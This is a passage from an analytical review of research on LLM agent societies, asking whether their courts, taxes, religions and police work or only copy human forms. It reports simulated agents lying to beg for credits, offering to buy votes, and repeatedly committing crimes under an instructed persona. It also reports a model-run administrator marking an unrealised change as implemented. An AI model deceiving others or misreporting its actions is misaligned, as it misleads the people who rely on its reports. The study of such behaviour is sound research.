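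Designers, by contrast, deliberately build in human templates. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) started from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Each function has four parts, which gives sixteen kinds of institution, including courts and "kinship and socialization". Ruan divided each kind into four yes-or-no items and checked them against OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents, and the services around it, including Moltbook. At most 19 per cent of the 64 items, or about 12, were present. Ruan found no coordination among the existing institutions and called them "functionally inert".

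That score comes from public documentation, so it mostly measures form. An agent platform could satisfy all 64 items and still settle no disputes, just as Mozambique's budget documents were better than its budget practice. Ruan presents the scheme as a specification for designers and does not predict that agents will comply with it.

Other designers borrow different templates. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for agent economies. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues propose a "governance graph" that sets out who may act, what monitors can observe and which actions bring penalties. They reason that as agents develop more human-like capabilities, people will need "more human-like alignment strategies" to keep them acting as people intend.

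How agents came to have an institution affects what an observer can conclude from it. If a designer wrote a court into the software, the agents did not copy it, though the designer may have borrowed the form of a court without its function. If a prompt mentioned taxes and the agents then adopted a tax, this is poor evidence of what the model would do without that prompt.

### What written descriptions leave out

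Statutes and textbooks describe courts in detail but seldom mention that a magistrate needs money to travel to court. People rarely write down what seems obvious to them. Linguists call this reporting bias, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which is constant but rarely written about. A model that learns about institutions from writing may therefore learn more about their offices and procedures than about the conditions they need to work.

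Research on picture captions offers indirect support. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that people who write captions systematically omit certain kinds of information, and that models trained on those captions do poorly at the kinds of reasoning that depend on it. Giving caption writers better instructions showed promise as a remedy.

Some knowledge may be hard to write down even for people who try. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. They compared models that used written criteria with models trained directly on the texts and verdicts. They estimated that written criteria could capture at least 85 per cent of people's shared preferences in law and journalism, but as little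 as 61 per cent in some other fields, with peer review and creative writing among the hardest to put into words. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in judging. This fits the idea that groups hold knowledge their members can't fully state, though Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out some other explanations.

None of this research tested what models know about courts or taxes, so the claim that text conveys an institution's form better than the conditions that support it is an inference. There are also reasons to doubt a strong version of the claim. Plenty of writing describes institutions that failed, including the studies of Solomon Islands, and a model can draw on it. The models that Spangher and colleagues trained on examples with verdicts also learned some of what the written criteria missed, so records of what people decided may teach a model more than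 rulebooks do.

A model may also be able to describe a condition that a human institution depends on but that its agents lack. For example, an agent can explain why judges need secure jobs without having a job to lose.

### Predictors with nothing at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that the main problem is that language models have no interests at stake, rather than that they lack information. They call the models "predictors, not parties". Developers first train a language model to predict text, and a predictor gains and loses nothing from the events it predicts. Cooperation, punishment and bargaining are problems only for those who could do better for themselves by acting against the group. Language models describe social life far better than older simulations did. Those simulations often used very simple agents, such as households that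 moved if too few neighbours resembled them, but even those agents had interests.

They add that text rarely reveals what people stood to gain or lose. Suppose a village chronicle records that every household paid its water dues. The households may have feared a fine, wanted their neighbours' respect, or had no choice because the miller deducted the dues from their grain. To tell which, a reader would need to know what would have happened to a household that refused, but the chronicle describes only what people did.

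Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro. Groups of four agents drew materials from a common store for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units at a time. There were three conditions, with 60 agents per model in each:

- Stated payoffs: the agents learned that they would receive the materials, but nothing carried over to the next period.
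- Persistent consequences: each agent began with a reserve of 50 units, added what it took and paid 20 units per period. The program permanently removed any agent whose reserve reached zero.
- Narrative only: the agents read the same scenario without an explanation of what happened to the materials.

To survive all eight periods under persistent consequences, an agent had to take at least (8 × 20 − 50) ÷ 8 = 13.75 units per period on average. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents became insolvent because they took too little, 13.4 units on average. So did 15 of the Llama agents and 19 of the Nova agents.

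Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would take at each of ten levels of average use by the others. None was a free rider, meaning an agent that would take the maximum regardless of what the others did. In an experiment with a different game, about 30 per cent of people were free riders. The insolvent agents did not answer, but they had taken the least, so they are unlikely to have been free riders.

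Persistent consequences changed some plans. When others took little, Llama agents without a reserve said they would take 30 units or more, while those with a reserve said about 18. Nova agents' plans changed in the same direction, but Claude agents' plans did not change detectably.

These results are weak support for the argument because, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment contained no real commons dilemma. The program granted every request in full even when the store was too low, and an empty store always refilled to 30 units. No agent could harm another by taking more, so free-riding was impossible, and its absence is little evidence of how agents would behave in a real conflict of interest.

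The insolvent Claude agents are more informative. They held back as if they were protecting a common resource, although the only real danger was to themselves. Some restraint was reasonable, because the scenario described a shared store that could run low. But simple programmed agents that each took exactly 13.75 units ended with 75 units still in the store, so restraint didn't require any agent to become insolvent. The Claude agents' behaviour fits the scenario's description better than its actual payoffs, though they may also just have planned badly.

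The uniform cooperation could have other explanations. Models often give nearly the same answer each time, a tendency known as mode collapse, and every agent in a condition received the same prompt. The cause may instead be the environment. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the surroundings, the order of events and the rules of interaction can dominate the results. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the institutional rules altered outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. Agents with a reserve may also have just followed the arithmetic in their prompt. That could explain why Llama and Nova agents moved towards their survival number, but not why there were no free riders.

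| Explanation | How to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have nothing at stake | Train some agents on the consequences of their own choices in games where interests partly conflict | A human-like mix of free riders and cooperators appears only after such training |
| Mode collapse | Give agents varied backgrounds and preferences | Free riders appear without any added stakes |
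| Poor environment | Build a world where one agent's taking really harms others | Behaviour becomes more human-like without new training |
| Obedience to stated arithmetic | Show agents the same running balance but never remove them | Agents make the same plans as when removal is real |

Language models can free ride. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to reason at length did so in a game about contributing to a public good. They reply that such models follow the incentives stated in the prompt and still have none of their own. This reply is hard to test, because an agent that reliably pursues a stated incentive may behave exactly like one that cares about it. A clearer disagreement is whether an agent must learn from its own gains and losses to have incentives of its own, or whether a fixed model with a goal and a lasting balance is enough. The pilot can't settle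 this, because none of its agents were trained on their own gains and losses.

### Testing the analogy point by point

In the original account of isomorphic mimicry, a ministry copies approved forms because a donor or superior rewards the likeness. A simulated town has no donor, but training could play a similar part, because developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. If raters liked orderly, official-looking documents, training would make the model more likely to write constitutions that look right. This is also an inference. Unlike a reform tied to a loan, which a government may drop once the money stops, a trained habit could persist in a town that nobody is watching.

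A human audience could also supply rewards. People who run agents may publicise runs that produce striking courts or religions and forget dull runs, or they may ask their agents for something entertaining. An observer would then see many institutions that someone selected or requested for their appearance.

Agents can copy institutions without any motive to deceive, but so can people, so the analogy mostly holds. British officers in southeastern Nigeria, for example, sincerely believed that every African society had chiefs. Agents could produce a court simply because courts usually follow constitutions in the text they learned from. The lack of a motive does affect the remedy, because paying for results instead of appearances can change a minister's behaviour but will change an agent's only if the agent responds to payment.

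The largest difference is that agents can write a court into a constitution with far less effort and fewer resources than a government needs to build a courthouse. Suppose that half of all new governments would use a court, and that 80 per cent of those build a courthouse, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Seeing a courthouse then raises the probability that a government would use a court from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose that half of all agent societies would use a court, and that 98 per cent of those write one into their constitution, compared with 95 per cent of the rest. Seeing the constitution raises the probability only from 50 to about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but agents do write rules readily. The Claude town in Emergence World ratified twelve measures on its first day, and each needed only six votes besides the proposer's. A constitution would be better evidence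 if writing or keeping it used up something the agents needed.

Human institutions may also depend on facts about people so basic that nobody lists them as conditions. A prison sentence deters someone who remembers it, dislikes it and can't live on elsewhere as a copy. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) notes that agents do not fear punishment and may not remember it. It adds that nothing enforced the constitution in the original Emergence World, where a report to the police station had no effect. The world's builders intended this, to see whether agents would follow rules without enforcement. Lawlessness there would therefore not show that agents can't run a police force.

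Agents might even need institutions that have no human counterpart. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that familiar economic institutions suit people, who can't copy their skills and who each remain one person. In a simulation, sixteen route-planning agents each had an exact copy, and eight customers posted 64 tasks. Under one set of rules, each copy became an independent supplier with its own account. Under another, the original owner licensed the skill to temporary workers that had no accounts and disappeared after each task. Under a third, original and copy shared a duty to perform the task, and whichever did it was paid. All three versions completed every task by the same routes and at the same times, but they differed in who owned the skill, who owed the work and who got paid.

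The simulation shows that several institutional forms can organise the same work. It does not show which is best, because no task failed and the agents had no reason to cheat. Gurney and Morstatter also acknowledge that a wider search might keep producing familiar human forms. If so, those forms would be useful for reasons that do not depend on human limits.

### Whether a group of agents is a society

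A court has little to do if nobody ever disagrees. It therefore matters whether a group of agents is a society at all, or only one system divided into parts. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose four criteria for a valid agent society:

- Individualised objectives: each agent can pursue its own goal, or its user's, even when that conflicts with others. The goals may be identical, as when every trader wants to maximise its own profit.
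- Rules and governance: shared constraints determine what agents may do, how they settle conflicts and what follows a violation.
- Autonomy: the agents make the decisions themselves, even if a person sets the general goal.
- Scale and complexity: a large population interacts over time and produces patterns that its individual members don't explain.

A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that work together on software fail the first criterion because they serve a single goal. Trading programs that rigidly execute their owners' strategies fail the third, so the members of any society in that market are the firms rather than the programs. Moltbook is large enough, but it is unclear from its public record how far users direct their agents or whether the agents have stable goals of their own. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet built a valid agent society by their definition.

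The criteria are proposals, and reasonable people could set them differently. A village of forty people can have a working court, so a small group of agents might too. The first criterion also conflicts with the predictor argument. For Lee and colleagues, an instruction to maximise profit can give an agent an individual objective, whereas Downes and colleagues would say that a goal in a prompt does not give the agent a stake. On either view, a court among agents that all have the same goal is a poor test of whether agents can run courts.

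### The case for shared templates

Borrowed human forms may still be useful to agents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that large populations of agents will need digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. Those people don't need to understand the whole institution. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

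A familiar human template can help agents when they only need to agree on a procedure. Suppose two agents must independently choose one of five equally good ways to settle a dispute. If they choose at random, they will pick the same one 20 per cent of the time. If training has made one option familiar, so that each agent picks it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, they will agree about 81 per cent of the time. Agents may also converge by copying one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that agents adopted options roughly in proportion to how often they could see them.

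But clear roles are not enough when someone has to lose. Auki had a courtroom with a place for a magistrate, but magistrates seldom came. The Sumerian scribe may not have understood the economy, but he presumably had a superior who would notice missing grain. Evans and colleagues offer no experiment showing that agents would perform such roles under pressure.

Downes and colleagues accept that agents without stakes can form conventions and spread ideas, and object only where individual and collective interests conflict. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives some support to this distinction. Conventions formed in ten of the twelve models tested. In human groups, letting people pay to punish one another raises contributions to a common fund, but when agents could do the same, contributions fell in four of the nine models that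 allowed a comparison.

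## Governments, religions and police in open-ended agent societies

In 2024 the company Altera filled a world with AI agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The agents talked, worked and voted. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reported that they also paid taxes, changed their laws and spread a religion. Later researchers, including the builders of Emergence World, compare their own agent societies with those in *Project Sid*.

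### Taxes and a religion in Minecraft

For the tax experiment, the researchers wrote a constitution that required villagers to put 20 per cent of their possessions into a community chest. Each village had 25 ordinary agents, three "influencers" prompted to argue either for or against taxes, and an election manager that turned the villagers' comments into amendments. Each run lasted 20 minutes. The villagers received a signal to pay every two minutes, and halfway through the run they were given a new constitution containing the amendments they had voted for.

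At first the villagers paid about 20 per cent in tax. In one village with anti-tax influencers, they voted to cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and their payments fell to 9 per cent. In other runs the influencers still campaigned, but the researchers froze the constitution, and payments stayed the same. Changing the written rule therefore changed what agents did, beyond any direct effect of the campaign, even though the village had no police.

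The vote is less impressive than the obedience because the voters followed a campaign whose demands the researchers had written. One anti-tax influencer's prompt specified that the tax "should be around 5-10%", the same range that the village adopted.

It is also unclear what the tax was for. The researchers measured what villagers put into the chest, but they describe nothing that the village bought, built or shared with the contents. In several runs, an agent with the role of guard chose to stand by the chests. Bromley and Powell would find little gap between policy and practice here, but testing whether the policy served any end would require a comparison with similar villages that had no tax.

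The agents' occupations also affected what they did. In a separate experiment, 30 agents with the same personality and general goal repeatedly chose their own tasks after reading what the others were doing. A language model later sorted them by their goals into occupations such as farmer, guard and artist. Farmers mostly gathered seeds and guards made fences. When the researchers removed the part of the program that tracked other agents' aims, the lasting division of labour disappeared.

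The researchers made 20 of the 500 agents priests of Pastafarianism, a real parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests' prompts said they could not help inviting others to join. The researchers counted an agent as a convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". This rule would count an agent as a convert even if it told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster. Agents could not lose their status, so the total could never fall, and it was still rising after two hours.

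This measures how far a phrase spread. It doesn't show whether converts shared food or kept promises more than other agents did, and one would need that kind of evidence to say that a cargo movement united its villages. *Project Sid* also acknowledges that agents trained on human writing can't show how democracy or money first arises.

### Moltbook's first nine days

On Moltbook, agents seemed to form institutions without a researcher scripting them. Moltbook is a Reddit-style message board that opened in late January 2026. Only agents can post there, and people take part through agents they run. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied its first nine days, in which 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The paper reported that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

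The evidence for these institutions is a keyword search of posts and comments, which found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion. This method can't distinguish an actual government from a conversation about one. A proposal for a senate and a complaint that nobody is in charge could both count as mentions of governance.

One of the religions, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a doctrine that memory survives in backup files. It had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, fewer than one in 500 of the site's agents. Zhang and colleagues describe the period from the fifth day as a "stable society", but their data ended on the ninth day.

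Zhang and colleagues were more sceptical about the quality of the interaction, calling the result an "illusion of sociality". Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that had any contact replied to each other. 88.8 per cent of comments answered the original post instead of another comment, and no thread went more than four levels deep. Agents founded 3,790 communities, 47.3 per cent of which died within an hour.

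These figures don't rule out every kind of institution, since a price list can be useful even if nobody replies to it. But a government needs agents to answer its proposals and carry out its decisions, and a community that lasts less than an hour has little time for either. Votes on the site were also a poor guide to opinion. The top post had a score of 730,718, about 27 points per agent. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included code for sending 50 votes at once.

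### Norms, tokens and the people behind the accounts

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 Moltbook agents for about a month and found more order. They grouped the posts in each of the 189 largest communities by similarity and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear convention. At least one group did in 130 of the communities (68.8 per cent).

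Agents also objected when others broke a convention. On 9 February, 96 per cent of new posts were machine-readable commands for mbc-20, a system for trading tokens modelled on one used with Bitcoin. Over the month, such commands appeared in 47 of the 160 communities that had nothing to do with tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in these 160 communities that discussed the commands in ordinary language, and 305 of those posts were complaints. Some complaints came from communities where the commands had never appeared.

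Complaints are better evidence of a norm than a keyword count, because a complaint shows that an agent recognised a breach. But Ostrom's rules-in-use also need someone to enforce them, and the number of complaints doesn't show whether anyone stopped posting commands. The conventions are ambiguous evidence too. A hundred accounts with one owner could produce a recurring pattern without agreeing on anything, and some of the patterns counted as conventions were the token commands themselves.

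The tokens had the form of a currency, and mbc-20 commands made up 57 per cent of the month's posts. The commands show accounts issuing and moving tokens, but do not show anyone accepting a token in exchange for something useful.

People were more involved in Moltbook than the idea of an agents-only site suggests. Posting rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, from which Zhang and colleagues inferred that people ran most of the agents interactively. This pattern is weak evidence that people chose the words, because it would also appear if owners switched their computers on in the morning. Stronger evidence comes from the 3,734 agents (13.7 per cent) that had similar names, posted at the same times or repeated the same text, as they would if they shared an owner. The largest operation posted one token command 2,411 times under 136 names. An outsider who reads a creed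 or constitution on Moltbook therefore can't tell how much came from a model and how much from a person's instructions.

Moltbook was still active in the spring, but a small number of accounts dominated it. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 accounts between 19 April and 3 May. A tenth of the accounts wrote 78 per cent of the posts, and the busiest posted every three and a half minutes on average. Cha and Kim could not verify that all the accounts were agents.

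They also looked for posts that spoke for AI agents as a group, for example by claiming rights or warning of a threat. Of the 227 accounts in this analysis, 26 made such claims, and two of those made 44 per cent of the total. The number of claims could therefore make a political awakening look more widespread among the agents than it was. The 99,952 mentions of governance could have been just as concentrated, since the total doesn't show how many accounts produced them.

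### Five towns with the same constitution

Emergence World provides firmer evidence because its software logged every action. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days each. All started with the same constitution, tools and ten roles, and differed only in which models ran the agents. Agents had to spend credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out.

| Model running the agents | Survivors out of ten | Crime | Government |
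|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 32 new articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate voting, 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Extreme | A few proposals, no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes, no new articles |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most votes, near deadlock, 15 new articles |

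The Claude town had the most laws and the least crime, but this doesn't show that the laws prevented crime. Across the other towns, government, order and survival did not go together. Everyone in the Gemini town survived despite continual arson and theft. The GPT-5-mini town had little crime but no working government, and everyone there died.

Better evidence comes from the mixed town, where the government was close to deadlock but the two Claude agents committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions. They were almost as peaceful as the agents in the Claude town, without that town's 32 articles. The model's training may have produced both the good behaviour and the laws. Two agents in one run are too few to be sure, but researchers could test this by running the Claude town without a town hall.

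Akkil and colleagues point out that the number of articles also doesn't show whether agents obeyed them. The Claude town's tax on inactivity could have collected a great deal or nothing. It is also unclear how much thought went into the laws. The agents' prompts told them not to vote for everything, but 98 per cent of the votes in the Claude town were in favour. The researchers treat anything above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping.

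Agents in Emergence World used credits to buy the energy that kept them alive. Agents in the mixed town gave one another an average of 4.44 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude town. Yet seven of the ten agents in the mixed town died, so this giving did not ensure that every agent had what it needed.

The researchers also used the logs to check what agents said against what they did. A language model flagged 28 messages in the mixed town as deceptive, but the records confirmed only 12 of them. Seven were not deceptive, including some accurate reports of theft, and nine could not be checked. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, yet the researchers could confirm only two completed deals in all five towns. The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed lies, with 18 messages in which agents begged for credits and claimed to have none when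 the ledger showed they had some. An observer who could see only the text, as on Moltbook, would have overestimated the corruption and might not have noticed that the begging agents were lying.

### The town hall and the police station

The designers supplied both the town hall and the police station, and the two looked equally official to an agent. Each had its own building, and an agent had to go there to use its procedure.

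When a proposal passed, a hidden administrator, also a language model, carried it out. The administrator could amend the constitution, register a new tool, create or delete an agent, or change the simulation's settings. By contrast, the software only recorded complaints to the police station. Laws in this town had force only if the administrator or the agents acted on them, whereas some other experiments let agents write laws as programs that run by themselves.

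Even the town hall sometimes reported changes that had not happened. In the mixed town, the agents proposed a new resident called Lux v1.07. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, so anyone relying on its records would have counted Lux as a resident, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux, adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything". Their preparations were reasonable, because implemented proposals had changed the town before.

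### What happened when reports led to sanctions

Since the police station did nothing, the original towns can't show whether a working one would have reduced crime. To test this, Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs, because the original software was not public. They used only Grok agents, deliberately choosing the most violent case. Each agent took one turn per game hour and could punch, intimidate or rob another agent, or set fire to a building.

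Their second study compared four main versions of the town, with five runs of three game days for each. One version blocked every crime before it could happen. In the version without enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. In another, victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station, and an accurate report led to a sanction with a probability taken from Australian crime statistics, such as 30 per cent for a punch. The agents in that version committed 267 crimes. The last version kept a signed record of every action, which proved every accurate report, and the agents committed 260 crimes.

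These totals don't establish that enforcement increases crime. With the signed record, single runs had between 2 and 123 crimes, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Agents also reported few crimes to the police (43 of 267 in one version and 11 of 260 in the other), because they had to walk to the station to do so. The station, like the courthouse at Auki, was of little use to anyone who found the journey too much trouble.

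In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. Witnesses' accounts proved 21 of 50 reports, and the signed record proved 36 of 39. Even so, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, which typically meant the agent's next turn.

One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Anchor was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations in its role description, which came from the original Emergence World. Sanctions did not change those instructions, and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as further conflict.

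The other nine agents, which had no instruction to fight, behaved differently. In the second study they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses and 9 with the signed record. Enforcement may have restrained them, but the prompts also told every agent how enforcement worked, and being told might have been enough.

The penalties may simply have been too small to deter an offender. At the settings the researchers used, an intimidation earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's pay, and a proven report cost 210. If agents report a third of all intimidations and every report is proven, the expected cost is:

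0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points

Where proof depended on witnesses, only 48.6 per cent of accurate reports succeeded, and the expected penalty was about 34 points. In both cases, offenders could expect to gain more from intimidation than they lost. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of intimidations to change that, so an offender who weighed gains against penalties would also have continued. But crime did not clearly fall when the researchers removed the benefits of influence in some runs, which suggests the agents were not weighing gains against penalties.

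Reporting also carried a risk, and a police force that can't protect its witnesses depends on their willingness to take it. When proof depended on witnesses, offenders in the second study went on to commit 28 crimes against agents that had reported them. With the signed record, they committed 33.

This evidence all comes from a single Grok model, with one dominant offender and a few short runs. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Two of the three designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the accompanying rule system, which can block a crime in advance. Evidence that punishment fails therefore makes their product look more necessary. They registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published every run, which makes selective reporting harder but doesn't make the test independent.

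### Penalties that agents only read about

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found that the threat of punishment sharply reduced crime. They created 10,000 agents with ages, incomes and other traits drawn from national statistics. Each agent faced a single decision, such as whether to steal from a luxury shop, with two legal options and one illegal one. Many more agents chose the crime when told that people rarely got into trouble. The crime rate fell as the consequences described in the prompt became harsher, and it reached zero when serious consequences were likely.

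The simulation ended after that decision, so no agent was caught or punished. The experiment shows that mentioning punishment changes a model's answer, but not that a police force changes behaviour. The crime rates may also be unreliable, since one of the two models had 12 per cent of agents commit an assault in a country where the real rate was 0.26 per cent.

The finding is compatible with Anchor's behaviour because Anchor had a standing instruction to seek conflict and the would-be shoplifters did not. A model may also respond more to what its prompt says about penalties than to the penalties themselves. Researchers could separate the two effects by announcing penalties but never imposing them in some towns, and imposing unannounced penalties in others.

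Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation in which a company employed three workers for four months and tried to maximise its profit, often by cutting wages or spending less on safety. Some runs had no law, while in others language models passed laws in response to disputes, judged lawsuits and set penalties. The workers' welfare, a score based on their cash, wages, hours and safety, averaged 67.5 with law and 58.8 without it. There were only six runs of each kind and the scores varied widely, so the gap is only suggestive. In runs that began with basic labour laws, welfare was lower when workers had to pay to sue and lost working time by doing so.

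The researchers then made the legal system corrupt by giving each law or ruling that favoured the workers a 70 per cent chance of being reversed. The average number of lawsuits filed by the workers fell from 7 to 3.7, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. The court kept the same form and received slightly more lawsuits overall, but it now worked in the company's favour.

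## Experiments that add, remove or move an agent institution

In 2026 several research teams ran the same agent society with and without an institution, or with different versions of it. Most of these societies are small and artificial, but the comparisons come closer to measuring what an institution does than a count of laws or police reports can.

### Laws that run as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and when those run out it starves and leaves the game permanently. If the lake can hold 100 units, the agents can catch 50 every round without depleting it, and they need only 35 in total.

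After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws written as short computer programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the fishery, returns it for repair if it fails, and shows the voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority then runs automatically in every later round. It can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury or the list of members.

Unlike the laws of Emergence World, a catch limit of eight units in the fishery works without anyone remembering it, reporting breaches or punishing them, because no agent can take nine. This nearly rules out what Bromley and Powell call policy–practice decoupling, but a law can still be useless. A limit of 12 units would always be obeyed and would still let five agents take 60 units from a lake that can spare 50.

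For comparison, Rehm ran the same game with agents that could talk but not legislate. Each version had 40 runs, five for each of eight models. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. When fish were plentiful, 52.5 per cent of runs succeeded without laws and 75 per cent with them. Rehm paired each run with laws with the run without laws that had the same model and random starting point. In 15 pairs only one run succeeded, and in 12 of those it was the run with laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 per cent. A benefit from laws is therefore plausible but not established.

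The laws brought hardly any benefit under scarcity. When the lake's capacity fell to 65, the success rate was 5 per cent both with and without laws. When it fell to 56, one run in 40 succeeded with laws and none succeeded without them.

### Why the vote was a bottleneck

A lake with a capacity of 56 yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The group must therefore live partly on savings, lose a member or let someone starve. The agents understood this well enough to draft laws to expel members but seldom passed them. The table covers the 2,171 laws proposed in the ordinary voting runs, at all three levels of scarcity.

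| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, with nobody yet affected in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Many of the proposed expulsion laws were also far harsher than necessary. In the scarcest setting, 91 of the 118 that named a target would have expelled at least two agents, although removing one would have been enough for a well-managed lake to sustain the rest. Only one of those 91 passed. It expelled four agents, including its author, and produced the only successful run in that setting. The success measure counts starvation but not expulsion, so a community of five that ended with one member scored as well as one that kept all five.

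Rehm then changed one part of the system at a time. In some runs, a single agent could pass laws without a vote. Every expulsion law then took effect, but only 15 per cent of these runs succeeded, which was not reliably better than the 2.5 per cent under majority rule. The single agent also enacted slightly fewer laws, so these runs don't isolate the effect of removing the vote. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, and every success came from reducing the number of members. Runs in which the treasury started with 100 units succeeded at the same rate, but ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five agents.

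The treasury held enough to cover the worst shortage, seven units a round, for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game lasts. Yet 29 of the 40 runs with a treasury still failed. The agents had to vote for a law to distribute the money before anyone received it, and no law could help if they had already overfished the lake.

The way a ballot described a law also strongly affected support for it. Rehm took one expulsion law from an earlier run and put versions of it to voters in an otherwise identical situation. When the law took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so the preview showed no effects, 54.7 per cent were in favour. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so they had not overlooked it. Adding a truthful line to that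 version naming the future victim reduced support to 32.6 per cent.

Legal procedure also affected votes. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note said that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. It fell by only 10 points when a note said that the expelled agent would not survive. The law being voted on met none of the three requirements, so a voter who took the first note seriously had good reason to reject it. The larger drop is therefore not clear evidence that voters put form over substance.

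### Elected leaders

Leaders may help even when they can't make anyone follow their plans. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, used a related simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource. Candidates publish plans for managing it, the other agents vote, and the winner's plan guides the next harvest. Each agent still decides privately how much to take. The researchers compared elected leaders with a fixed leader and with no leader. They report that elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent.

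It is hard to tell how much of this came from the election itself. Only the leader saw what every agent had caught, and reported on it to the group. The candidates also had assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive, and voters most often chose those who wanted to maximise the group's reward. A public record of catches, or a well-meaning but unelected leader, might have had much the same effect.

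### Penalties that nobody could apply

When a law is only text, agents can write rules that nothing in their world can carry out. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted for, rules that a search program found, and no rules at all. Six agents played each of three games: gathering materials on a grid, contributing to a common pool, and trading. In every game, an overseer regularly removed the worst-performing agent.

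In the voting version, the agents began with a blank constitution and could propose and vote on amendments every ten turns. In the search version, a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules, a simulation scored each attempt, and the program built on the better ones. The researchers then gave the finished rules to new groups, which could not change them. They ran every version ten times per game. The score combined productivity, survival and a deduction for conflict.

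| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Common pool | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The search rules did clearly better than the others in the first two games, but no version stood out in trading. The voted rules did reliably better than no rules only in the common pool.

In the pool game, an agent could pay one token to take three from another. Costly punishment of this kind raises contributions in human groups, and the search found a rule that agents should use it against anyone who contributed less than the maximum. No group of voting agents proposed anything similar in 30 runs across the three games. In 29 of those runs, they instead adopted penalties that an outside authority would have to impose. One group of traders wrote that three consecutive warnings would put a trader on a "performance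 improvement plan". Another constitution assigned struggling agents a mentor and cut their share of resources by 5 per cent. Such measures are familiar from personnel departments, but the simulation had nobody to run the plan and no program to cut the share.

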